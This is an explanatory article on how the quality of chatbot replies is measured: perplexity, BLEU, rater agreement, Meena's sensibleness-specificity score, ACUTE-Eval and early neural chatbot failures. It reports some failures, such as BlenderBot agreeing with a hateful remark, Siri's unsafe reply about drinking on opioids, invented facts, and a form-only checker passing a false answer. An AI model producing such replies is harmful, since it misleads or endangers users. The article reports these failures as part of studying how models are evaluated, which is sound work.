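# Measuring the response quality of conversational language models against human preferences

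## Chat models and what it means for an answer to be good

A chat model is a computer program that takes a message in ordinary language and writes a reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People bring these programs almost every kind of request, from sums to wedding speeches, and for most requests there is no list of right answers. So to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, developers show people replies from both and record which they prefer. Developers also train models on those records. Both practices depend on what people consider a good reply, and a reply can have some of the qualities that make it good without having the others.

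### How a chat model writes

A chat model is built on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In English, tokens are mostly whole words, but other languages use more tokens per word. For example, *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a 12-word German sentence that comes to 27 tokens.

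The prompt is the text a user sends, and the response is the text the model returns. Developers usually put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin quote a system prompt that instructs Anthropic's Claude to give concise responses to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex questions. Some of a model's tendencies in response length therefore come from such instructions.

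A chat model writes its response one token at a time. In a simplified example where the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and only four tokens could come next, the model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities: 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" for the next token is 77%. The model stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. This procedure doesn't fix the length of an answer beforehand, and any training that makes the end token more or less likely will make answers shorter or longer.

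Always choosing the most probable next token produces generic, repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities often spoils sentences, because each odd token is rare but there are many of them. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 44% to 59% and "that" falls from 8% to 2%. At 0.1, "all" reaches 95%. Because some chance normally remains, the same model can give both good and poor answers to the same prompt, so a single response is only a sample of what it does.

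The same probabilities yield a score for the model itself, called perplexity. Take a text the model has not seen, multiply together the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, turn the result upside down, and take the root that matches the number of tokens. If the real continuation above was "all the", the calculation is:

perplexity = (1 / (0.44 × 0.77))^(1/2) ≈ 1.7

A perplexity of 1.7 means that the model was choosing among roughly 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* gives the two limiting cases: a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary.

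Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, not how good its own replies are. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, a survey from Facebook's AI laboratory, cite work in which perplexity tracked human ratings closely among models of one class. But they point out that changing how a model picks its tokens can alter people's ratings dramatically while perplexity barely changes. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens.

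### How training shapes the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right token more probable. Repeated over billions of tokens, this teaches the model grammar, many facts and some arithmetic, but it does not teach the model to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure of OpenAI's GPT, in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old and the model wrote another request, for an explanation of the theory of gravity. A second request could plausibly come next on a web page, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

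Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat model, these are often tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and the model learns to predict the response from the instruction. Its ability to follow instructions carries over to tasks outside the set. Because the model learns by imitation, it also picks up the length and style of the example responses. An obvious gap in this kind of fine-tuning is that it never shows the model what to avoid.

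In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and each one receives a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-reward responses more likely and the rest less likely. A program can score the answer to a sum by checking the final number, but no such program exists for advice about a quarrel with a sister. Roller and colleagues observe that open conversation has no natural reward. Developers therefore use people's choices between responses, often through a reward model, a second model that predicts those choices.

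### Four meanings of quality

A response can be correct, in that what it states is true. It can follow the request, doing what the user asked in the form the user wanted. The person can prefer it to an alternative. And it can benefit the person later, once the conversation is over. Most of the time these go together, which is why a single score is tempting. A very ordinary question is enough to separate them. Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the hottest, and three responses come back:

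- The one-word answer: "Venus."
- The explained answer: "Venus, at about 465 °C. Mercury is closer to the Sun, but it has almost no atmosphere to hold heat. Venus has a thick layer of carbon dioxide that traps it."
- The flawed answer: "Venus, at about 465 °C. It orbits closer to the Sun than any other planet, so it receives the most sunlight, and its thick clouds keep the heat from escaping."

The one-word answer and the explained answer are correct. The flawed answer names the right planet but gives a false reason, since Mercury is the closest to the Sun. A program that only looks for the word "Venus" would pass all three, so even a judgment of correctness depends on how much of the response someone checks.

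All three answers also follow the request as it stands. If the user had added "in one word", the answer with an explanation would have failed to comply, even though it is true. Software can check this kind of compliance without using any facts about astronomy, and some models are trained with such checks. Jurafsky and Martin show prompts that require certain keywords or more than 30 sentences, with a checker that verifies only the form. One prompt asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires one of three set phrases, so the false answer "My answer is yes" passes.

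Preference depends on who is asking. Somebody filling in a crossword wants the one-word answer. A curious ten-year-old probably wants an explanation, and has no means of telling the explained answer from the flawed one: they are about as long and sound equally sure. Real records of people's choices contain cases like this. In one that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from HH-RLHF, a public collection of such choices, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruit. The rejected response was "Yes." The chosen one opened with an admission of ignorance and went on to assert that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies, which is false. The textbook's comment is that training on such pairs seems to help anyway, provided the chosen response is better than the rejected one. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it means a preference only ever ranks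 the responses on offer, and both may be bad. (The ketchup winner was also much the longer of the two, and a taste for length beyond what the content earns, or length bias, is a known hazard.)

Later benefit is the hardest to see. A pupil who carries the flawed answer into an exam will lose marks for it. The explained answer may also serve a pupil poorly if the homework was to work out the reason. Jurafsky and Martin list studies in which people who used AI tools understood concepts less well, or gave up sooner once they no longer had the tool. A person who judges a response half a minute after reading it cannot observe these effects.

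Preference is nevertheless the sense of "good" that developers can most easily collect data on, because they can ask people which answer they prefer on any subject. Truth, compliance and later benefit affect these data only to the extent that the person choosing notices and cares about them.

### Why conversation has no answer key

Some questions can be scored without a human judge. MMLU, a common test of language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share a model gets right. Translation has no single right answer, but researchers long settled for comparing the machine's version with a human translator's, using a formula that counts the words and short phrases they share. The best-known of these formulas is BLEU, which researchers later used on chat models.

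*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed why metrics borrowed from machine translation, such as BLEU, are a poor fit for dialogue. In its opening example, one friend suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the other friend declines and proposes something active. In a model's reply, the friend accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. A person might well give either reply, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of zero.

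To compare automatic scores with human judgment on a larger sample, 25 volunteers from a computer science department rated replies from 1 to 5. Each volunteer saw 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum, with five candidate replies to each. On the Twitter replies, the best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. On the technical replies, no automatic score had a statistically significant correlation. Part of the mismatch came from length, because the simplest BLEU score penalized replies that were longer or shorter than the reference, which was one particular human's reply. Twitter replies that differed in length from the reference by more than about six words had an average BLEU score of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the others, while the average human ratings were nearly the same (2.57 and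 2.66).

A low correlation does not by itself prove that a formula is flawed. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) rightly notes that a formula and a person may be measuring different aspects of quality. In the movie example, though, it is hard to name an aspect of quality on which the model's reply deserves zero.

Another approach is to watch what users do instead of asking them. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational programs, counted how many turns a conversation lasted before the user gave up. Roller and colleagues doubt that this captures quality, because a program that keeps asking for clarification will prolong the conversation and annoy users. They add that long or frequent use may only show that the program has created a habit. In 2020 they described human trials as the standard for all research on dialogue.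 Jurafsky and Martin, writing in 2026, still hold that there is no "correct conversation" and that asking people is best. Developers now often use a language model as the judge to save money, but they commonly check its judgments against those of human experts on a small sample.

### When raters agree, and when they only seem to

A rater is anyone who judges responses, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user. If raters replace an answer key, it matters whether a different rater would give the same judgement. The simplest measure of this is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement.

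The agreement rate can mislead on its own, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one answer is much more common than the other. Ron Artstein gives an example from biology, where annotators searched a text of over 19,000 tokens for passages about the renaming of genes, and only about 200 tokens qualified. If two annotators had each marked 200 tokens with none in common, they would still have agreed on 98% of the text.

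The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement that raters reached with the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 80% of responses acceptable. If their verdicts were independent, they would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the raters agree in 75% of cases, kappa is only (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Kappa for Artstein's annotators would be just below zero.

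Agreement between raters on chat responses tends to fall between chance and full agreement. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected if they had guessed evenly among the four. This implies that any two raters agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These comparisons slightly overstate how far the raters exceeded chance, because people favour some labels over others and so agree by accident more often than even guessing implies.

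People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters who saw the same question twice gave the same score 82% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.69. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted measures may suit many tasks better than unweighted ones, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

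Raters can agree and still be wrong. Two people who both believe that Venus is the closest planet to the Sun will agree that an answer saying so is correct. Averaged ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree only moderately, because errors peculiar to one rater tend to cancel. In a study by Liu and colleagues, the volunteers' median kappa was only about 0.55, after two of the 25 had been dropped for agreeing too little with the rest. Yet when the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. This task was easier than choosing between two competent replies, because the candidates for each conversation ranged from a reply taken at random from elsewhere to one that a person had written for the purpose.

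## Why early neural chat models gave empty answers

Some of the replies that Liu and colleagues showed their volunteers came from neural networks, which had only recently been used for conversation. Most earlier chat programs followed handwritten rules. From about 2015, researchers trained networks on millions of exchanges from Twitter and film subtitles, so that the program could learn from examples what sort of line follows another. They took the method from machine translation, treating the message as the foreign sentence and the reply as its translation. But a message has far more acceptable replies than a sentence has translations, because a reply doesn't have to mean the same thing as the message. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) traces this weakness in the analogy back to the earliest work of this kind.

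The networks wrote fluent sentences. For about five years, those sentences were also often empty, inconsistent, repetitive, offensive or false.

### What went wrong

Early neural chat models often gave empty replies. For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, then asked it what it was doing, its name and its age. Its top-ranked reply to all three questions was "I don't know." In a larger test on film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's replies. A network trained on Twitter conversations could respond sensibly to small talk such as "How are you doing?", but when a user mentioned a song from their parents' wedding, it replied "I have no idea what you're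 talking about".

When the replies were specific, they often contradicted each other. The network in *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when asked what it did. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) reports similar contradictions from a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and its age as 16, then 18. Different Twitter users might well give these answers, but one person would not give them all.

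Repetition showed up most clearly when Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, let two copies of a network talk to each other. By the third line of one conversation, the copies were telling each other "See you later", and they never stopped. Later models repeated themselves less obviously. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's BlenderBot, reports that "do you have" came up 110 times in 100 of BlenderBot's conversations with paid workers, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human conversation. BlenderBot also tended to claim a pet dog whenever the user had one. In a single conversation this looks like friendly interest, so a rater who reads only one can easily miss the repetition.

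Networks that learn from the internet also learn its manners. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid people to provoke chat models into offensive replies. When one of them said that old people were gross, BlenderBot agreed and changed the subject to its dogs. On 180 conversations of this kind, raters found only 55% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable, and 52.8% of those from DialoGPT, a similar model from Microsoft. (People were trying to cause trouble here, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.)

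*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three dangers: a program can agree with a hateful remark, produce harmful content of its own, or give bad advice when someone's safety depends on it. The paper's starkest example comes from Siri, which is not a chat model of this kind. A test subject said they were taking OxyContin, an opioid, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the subject concluded that it was fine to drink until then.

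Xu and colleagues note that a model that always said it didn't know how to respond would be inoffensive but dull. They tested a similar approach by training BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages with a fixed, polite non-answer. People preferred the original BlenderBot in 60% of comparisons. When the researchers trained it to suggest a new topic instead, the preference for the original was no longer statistically significant, so a model can avoid offence without giving empty answers.

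Neural chat models produced invented facts from the start. The network that described itself as both a lawyer and a doctor also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. Five years later, BlenderBot's answers drew on much more knowledge, and its invented facts were harder to spot. It described Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, as an Italian football player, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. A version that looked things up in Wikipedia described both men correctly, but it did no better, and if anything worse, when people compared whole conversations. The developers attribute this to the conversations being short, beginning with "Hi!" and rarely requiring any knowledge.

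### Why the likeliest reply is an empty one

Vinyals and Le admitted in their abstract that they were optimizing the wrong objective. Their network, like the others, was trained to maximize likelihood, that is, to give as much probability as possible to the replies people actually gave. A small made-up example shows where this goes wrong.

Suppose the training data contain 100 replies to "How old are you?" Ninety replies each give a different age, and the other ten are "I don't know." A network that learns these data perfectly will give each age a probability of 1% and "I don't know" a probability of 10%. If the program picks the most likely reply, it will answer "I don't know", even though 90% of the replies in the data gave an age.

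Real data split the specific answers in the same way. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives "23", "27" and "40" as valid replies to the question about age, all of which occur in the training data. Differences in wording split the answers further. When asked its name, the network of Li and colleagues gave "My name is John" and "My name's John" almost the same score, as two separate candidates. People who don't know the answer, however, mostly say "I don't know".

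"I don't know" also fits nearly any message. In the training data it follows questions about names, plans, football and other subjects, so the network learns to give it a high probability even after a message unlike any in that data. The phrase doesn't have to be very common for this to happen. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data contained it.

Li and colleagues report the scores that led to the model's reply about age. Each score is the log-likelihood of a reply (the logarithm of its probability), averaged over its tokens. A score of 0 would mean certainty, and lower scores mean less likely text. "I don't know" scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 45% and 19% per token. "I'm fine", which doesn't answer the question, also scored higher than "Twenty-five", at −1.06.

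The evidence suggests that the program gave empty replies because they were the most probable ones, not because it searched badly. The researchers used beam search, which extends many partial replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, in this case 200 at a time. They also tried the cruder method of taking the best token at each step, which misses some of the likeliest replies. On Twitter messages, beam search produced slightly less varied text because it was better at finding the most probable reply.

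The empty answers come from training for likelihood and then choosing the likeliest reply. In the made-up example, a program that picked replies at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would give an age 90% of the time. Li and colleagues considered random sampling but preferred a proper objective to adding randomness to an inadequate one. Calling the training objective inadequate seems a little unfair, since the network in the example has learned exactly how people reply. But real networks learn less perfectly, and sampling from them can produce nonsense. In 2020, BlenderBot's developers were still using beam search, with a minimum reply length to get more detail.

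### Subtracting what is common anyway

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed is to reward a reply for suiting the message and to mark it down for being common. Call the message S and the reply T. The usual method picks the T with the highest log p(T|S), the log-probability of the reply given the message. The new method starts from mutual information, which compares how often S and T occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

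log [ p(S,T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ]

The probability of the pair, p(S,T), equals p(S) × p(T|S). The p(S) cancels, which leaves:

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown. It is high for "I don't know" and low for "Twenty-five". The researchers added a weight, λ, to control how heavily a common reply is marked down:

score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The table below applies this to the question about age. The middle column contains measured values, while the values of log p(T) are invented for illustration. All figures are averages per token.

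| Reply | log p(T), illustrative | Log-probability given the message, measured | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1.0 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| "I'm fine" | −1.4 | −1.06 | −0.36 |
| "Twenty-five" | −3.0 | −1.64 | −0.14 |

"Twenty-five" now comes first. With these numbers it overtakes "I don't know" once λ is above 0.425.

Bayes' theorem gives another form of the same score. It allows log p(T) to be replaced by log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). The term log p(S) is the same for every candidate reply, so it can go, and the score becomes:

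(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new term, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. Someone who overhears only the reply can make a fair guess at the question if it is "Twenty-five", but not if it is "I don't know".

Both forms use networks trained in the ordinary way and change only how the program chooses among replies. The subtracting form can work token by token. The Bayes form needs a finished reply, so one network generates a list of candidates, and a second network, trained to predict messages from replies, helps reorder them.

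Subtracting log p(T) also gives a large bonus to garbled sentences, which are also rare and so have a very low log p(T). In theory this does no harm as long as λ is below 1, because a garbled reply should be just as improbable after the message. If "Twenty-five you old" has a log probability of −7 both on its own and after the message, its score with λ = 0.5 is −3.5 and it loses badly. But if the network wrongly gives it −3 after the message, its score rises to +0.5 and it beats every reply in the table. Li and colleagues found that the method did select ungrammatical replies in this way. Since the garbling tended to come late in a sentence, they applied the subtraction only to the first few words.

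In *What makes a good conversation?*, See and colleagues (2019) ran into the same limit with a simpler method that raised the probability of rare words. When a user said they were studying law, the network replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" without the adjustment. A moderate push towards rare words added a question about how long the user had been studying. A stronger push produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". The setting at which replies stopped making sense varied between messages, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

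The remedy made replies more varied. Li and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different words in all the replies by the total number of words. On film dialogue, subtraction raised this figure from 0.0056 to 0.0184, and the figure for pairs of neighbouring words from 0.0136 to 0.066. On Twitter, the reordering form did best, raising the figure for single words from 0.023 to 0.051. But more varied replies were not always better. An older system built on phrase translation reached 0.098, and human judges liked its replies much less.

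The human comparison tested only the reordering form, using 1,000 Twitter messages and five judges for each pair of replies. That form beat the ordinary network by an average of 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14, and the older phrase-translation system by 0.29. These gains are real but should be given less weight, because the instructions told the judges to prefer the more specific reply. In a separate test without that instruction, judges gave the new replies an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality. They did not rate the ordinary network's replies this way, so this test can't show an improvement.

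The remedy also did not fix the other failures. The two copies that kept repeating "See you later" to each other were already using it. Its candidate replies to the question about age included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long". A computer program has no age, so these replies were all either invented or nonsensical, and "I don't know" was arguably the most honest reply on the list.

### Why word overlap did not expose the problem

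Researchers in 2015 could easily spot empty replies by reading them, but their usual automatic score, BLEU, helped much less. BLEU calculates the share of a reply's words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for two-word sequences and usually for three- and four-word sequences. It takes the geometric mean of these shares, then lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the reference.

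Suppose the person in the test data answered "Thirty-four, why?" The replies "Twenty-five" and "I don't know" both score zero because they share no words with it, so the score can't distinguish an answer from a non-answer.

Other automatic scores did no better. The table lists more of the rank correlations Liu and colleagues found between automatic scores and their volunteers' ratings.

| Score | Twitter | Technical help forum |
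|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, based on the longest shared sequence | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word meanings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", so part of it had come from words that carry almost no meaning. The four-word version barely worked. Only four replies shared enough with their reference to score above a billionth, and the rest of its correlation came from a small correction that gives some credit for shorter matches.

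The score in the table's fifth row represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a reply can match its reference without sharing words. This score was sometimes wrong too. In one conversation, a user said they had never felt sadder, and the candidate reply was "i'm just so happy for you". Volunteers rated the reply poorly, but it received high meaning-based scores, probably because "happy" is close to "welcome", a word in the reference.

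The study shows that the scores were poor guides to quality in general, but it doesn't test them specifically on empty replies such as "I don't know". Two of the three programs that supplied candidates only selected existing replies, so people had originally written four of the five candidates for each conversation.

Some evidence also favours BLEU. In the work of Li and colleagues, the remedy raised BLEU on Twitter from 4.31 to 5.22. But they had set the method's weights to maximise BLEU, and they had chosen the test conversations partly for interest, with several references each, so that dull replies would score lower. On the same kind of test a year later, Li and colleagues measured 5.82 for a network that contradicted itself about its age and only 6.08 for human replies, although the human replies had one reference fewer to match. Scores this close are weak evidence of which is better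 to talk to.

### What is left of these failures

Making models larger did not fix every problem. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to follow instructions. The examples in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) still include vague replies to specific questions, as well as detailed replies with factual mistakes.

The chat models of 2025 and 2026 have largely stopped answering everything with "I don't know", but they still tend to produce generic text, as Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook confirms. This tendency is one reason why chat programs still choose tokens partly at random.

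Among the faults of early chat models, invented facts have been the most persistent. Jurafsky and Martin still count them among the main problems of language models. They explain that training a model to predict likely text does nothing to ensure that the text is true, which was equally the case in 2015. Today's invented facts are much harder to spot than a claim that spiders have three legs, and a rater who doesn't already know the answer may well prefer them to an honest "I don't know".

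## Rating one reply and choosing between two

Automatic scores missed faults that anyone could spot by reading, so researchers kept asking people to judge replies. They can ask a person to rate one reply or to choose the better of two. Two chat models can look far apart under one method and about equal under the other.

### What each question asks of a rater

In absolute rating, the rater sees one reply or one conversation and scores it. The score is usually a Likert rating, on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, but it can also be a yes or no answer to a question such as "Does this reply make sense?" In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same message, or two whole conversations, and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

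Absolute rating requires raters to agree on what a 4 means and to apply that standard consistently. Suppose a strict rater would give the explained answer about Venus a 3 and the flawed one a 2, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer the explained answer, but if the strict rater sees only that answer and the lenient rater sees only the flawed one, the flawed answer gets the higher score, 4 to 3.

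A comparison avoids this mistake, because each rater holds both answers to the same standard. But it doesn't record how good the rater thinks each answer is, so the strict rater's choice doesn't show that they had a low opinion of both.

Researchers also have to decide how much a rater judges at once. Per-turn evaluation collects a judgement on every reply, which shows where a conversation went wrong. Per-conversation evaluation collects one judgement on the whole conversation, which is better at catching contradiction and repetition, such as a model saying "See you later" several times in a row when each reply would be fine on its own.

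The conversations can come from fixed prompts or free chat. With fixed prompts, every model answers the same messages, so their replies can be compared directly, but the comparison covers only what the researchers thought to include. In free chat, people talk to the model about whatever they want. This is closer to ordinary use, but each model gets different messages and can influence what they are about.

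### Meena and the safe answer

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chat model Meena and a way of rating its replies. Raters answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each reply. They first judged whether it made sense in the conversation, and were instructed to answer no if anything seemed off, including a factual error. If it made sense, they judged whether it was specific to that conversation. For example, if someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer passes both tests.

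To show why one question was not enough, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT. On that question alone, a program with two stock phrases beats a neural network trained on real conversations. None of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, however, while 39% of DialoGPT's did. Google's final score is the average of the two percentages:

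GenericBot: (70% + 0%) / 2 = 35%

DialoGPT: (62% + 39%) / 2 ≈ 51%

This puts the two programs in the right order, but the equal weighting is a choice, and a reply that makes sense without being specific still earns half a point. XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chat program, scored only 31% in free chat, less than GenericBot did on fixed prompts. The settings differ, and XiaoIce was at a disadvantage because most of the volunteers shared one account and the public version was a reduced one. Even so, people would almost certainly rather talk to XiaoIce than to GenericBot.

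The fixed prompts were 1,477 openings of one to three turns, and five crowd workers judged each reply. In free chat, each program had 100 or more conversations of at least 14 turns each. Meena scored 79% in free chat and humans scored 86%. The human replies were almost always sensible (97%) but specific only 75% of the time, since people also run out of things to say. DialoGPT scored 48%, and two older programs, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56% each. Cleverbot had scored only 44% on the fixed prompts. The researchers suspect it did better in free chat because it could steer towards familiar topics and got credit for greetings and goodbyes.

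Individual raters often disagreed. On the fixed prompts, the agreement rate was 76% for sensibleness and 66% for specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters, was low, at 0.42 and 0.30 respectively. The averages were much steadier, typically varying by only one or two percentage points when the researchers tested the same version of Meena seven times with fresh replies.

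The study's most surprising result was that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts other people's text, accounted for 93% of the variation in the free-chat score across versions of Meena (R² = 0.93). Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a human-level score might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, but Meena's last gains came from other changes. A change in how it picked tokens raised the score to 74%. About a third of conversations with the basic version had contained repetition of earlier turns. In one, Meena ended joke after joke with "Because he was outstanding in his field!" A rule against such repetition helped to raise the score to 79%.

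*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper that introduced BlenderBot, criticizes Google's evaluation of Meena. It says that Google employees held the conversations and knew which program they were talking to, since the logs contain phrases such as "Hi Meena!" It also says that Google had not released the exact wording of its questions, which made the results hard to compare with anyone else's. Adiwardana and colleagues report instead that crowd workers chatted with Meena, while company volunteers chatted only with Mitsuku, XiaoIce and each other. But the greetings show that some people knew they were talking to Meena, and using different groups of people for different programs is itself a weakness.

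The BlenderBot team also found that people don't always prefer the model with lower perplexity. Their model with 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a perplexity of 12.2 on Reddit comments, compared with 13.3 for their model with 2.7 billion. When raters chose which one they would rather talk to at length, the smaller model won 56% to 44%. The margin is modest, but perplexity should be most reliable for comparing models this similar. The two did about equally well against Meena on sounding human. Raters also liked BlenderBot far more when it had a minimum reply length, which doesn't change the network or its perplexity.

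### Whole conversations side by side

BlenderBot's developers used the ACUTE-Eval method. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, designed it to combine the advantages of comparing models with those of judging a whole conversation. People first chat with each model, and the researchers keep the transcripts. A new rater then sees two transcripts side by side, one from each model, with the human's lines in grey. The rater picks the better model and gives a short reason. The researchers then use a standard significance test to calculate how often coin tosses would produce a result at least as lopsided. With 100 comparisons, a model has to win at least 61 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

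The wording of the question affected how often raters agreed. The researchers showed about 20 people a conversation with a human and one with a weak, repetitive model, and measured what share gave the most popular answer. Agreement was 87.5% for "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and 82.5% for "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?", but only 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" A longer question, which asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring and then name the interesting one, reached 86.7%. The researchers kept the wordings with the most agreement. But they tested all the wordings for a given quality on a single pair of conversations, and with about 20 people, one person's answer shifts the result by about five points, so only the larger differences mean much.

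As a simple safeguard, the researchers give each worker a first comparison with an obvious answer and drop anyone who gets it wrong. They also ran trials with the same model on both sides. The results were close to 50–50, so raters had no strong habit of choosing the left or right.

The method uses stored transcripts, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one without running the old one again. BlenderBot's developers could therefore compare it with Meena, which Google had not released. BlenderBot won 75% of these comparisons on the long-conversation question and 65% on which speaker sounded more human. Against transcripts of two people talking, it won 49% on the long-conversation question.

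Meena's developers did not believe that they had nearly matched human conversation, and they attributed the result to the short, shallow chats. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) report that two annotators both classed 44 of the first 50 Meena conversations in Google's published set as small talk, along with 49 of the first 50 conversations between humans. People told only to chat evidently make small talk with both chatbots and humans.

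In a small follow-up, one tester held 16 kinds of conversation, such as breaking bad news and asking for a favour, with BlenderBot and with a person. Five judges compared each pair of conversations. They typically preferred the person in 15 of the 16 kinds, and persuasion was a draw. The person also won easily at small talk, so the choice of topic can't fully explain the person's advantage. The tester knew which partner was the program and had instructions to keep pressing the subject even if BlenderBot's answers stopped making sense. Those instructions alone may have exposed more of its weaknesses than a polite chat would.

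ACUTE-Eval can also use conversations between each model and itself, which cost almost nothing to produce. For one set of models, the resulting ranking matched the one from conversations with people, except that one model broke down when it talked to itself and fell to last place.

Li and colleagues present their method, ACUTE-Eval, as more sensitive than Likert ratings, meaning that it more often finds a statistically significant difference between two models. Their results are mixed. For conversations about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in 8 of 10 pairings and Likert ratings found them in 6. For getting-to-know-you chats, Likert ratings of engagement found significant differences in 5 of 9 pairings, while ACUTE-Eval found them in all 9 with self-chats but only 3 with human chats.

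### Five methods and no winner

Three years later, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five evaluation methods on the same models. The researchers tested BlenderBot against three altered versions of itself: one without the minimum reply length, a much smaller one, and one with no fine-tuning on conversations. They expected the standard version to be better each time, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table gives the standard version's win rates when the question was which model people preferred. For the two rating methods, the researchers drew ratings at random from each model and counted how often the standard version's were higher.

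| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choosing between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choosing between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Yes-or-no rating of every reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Likert rating of the conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

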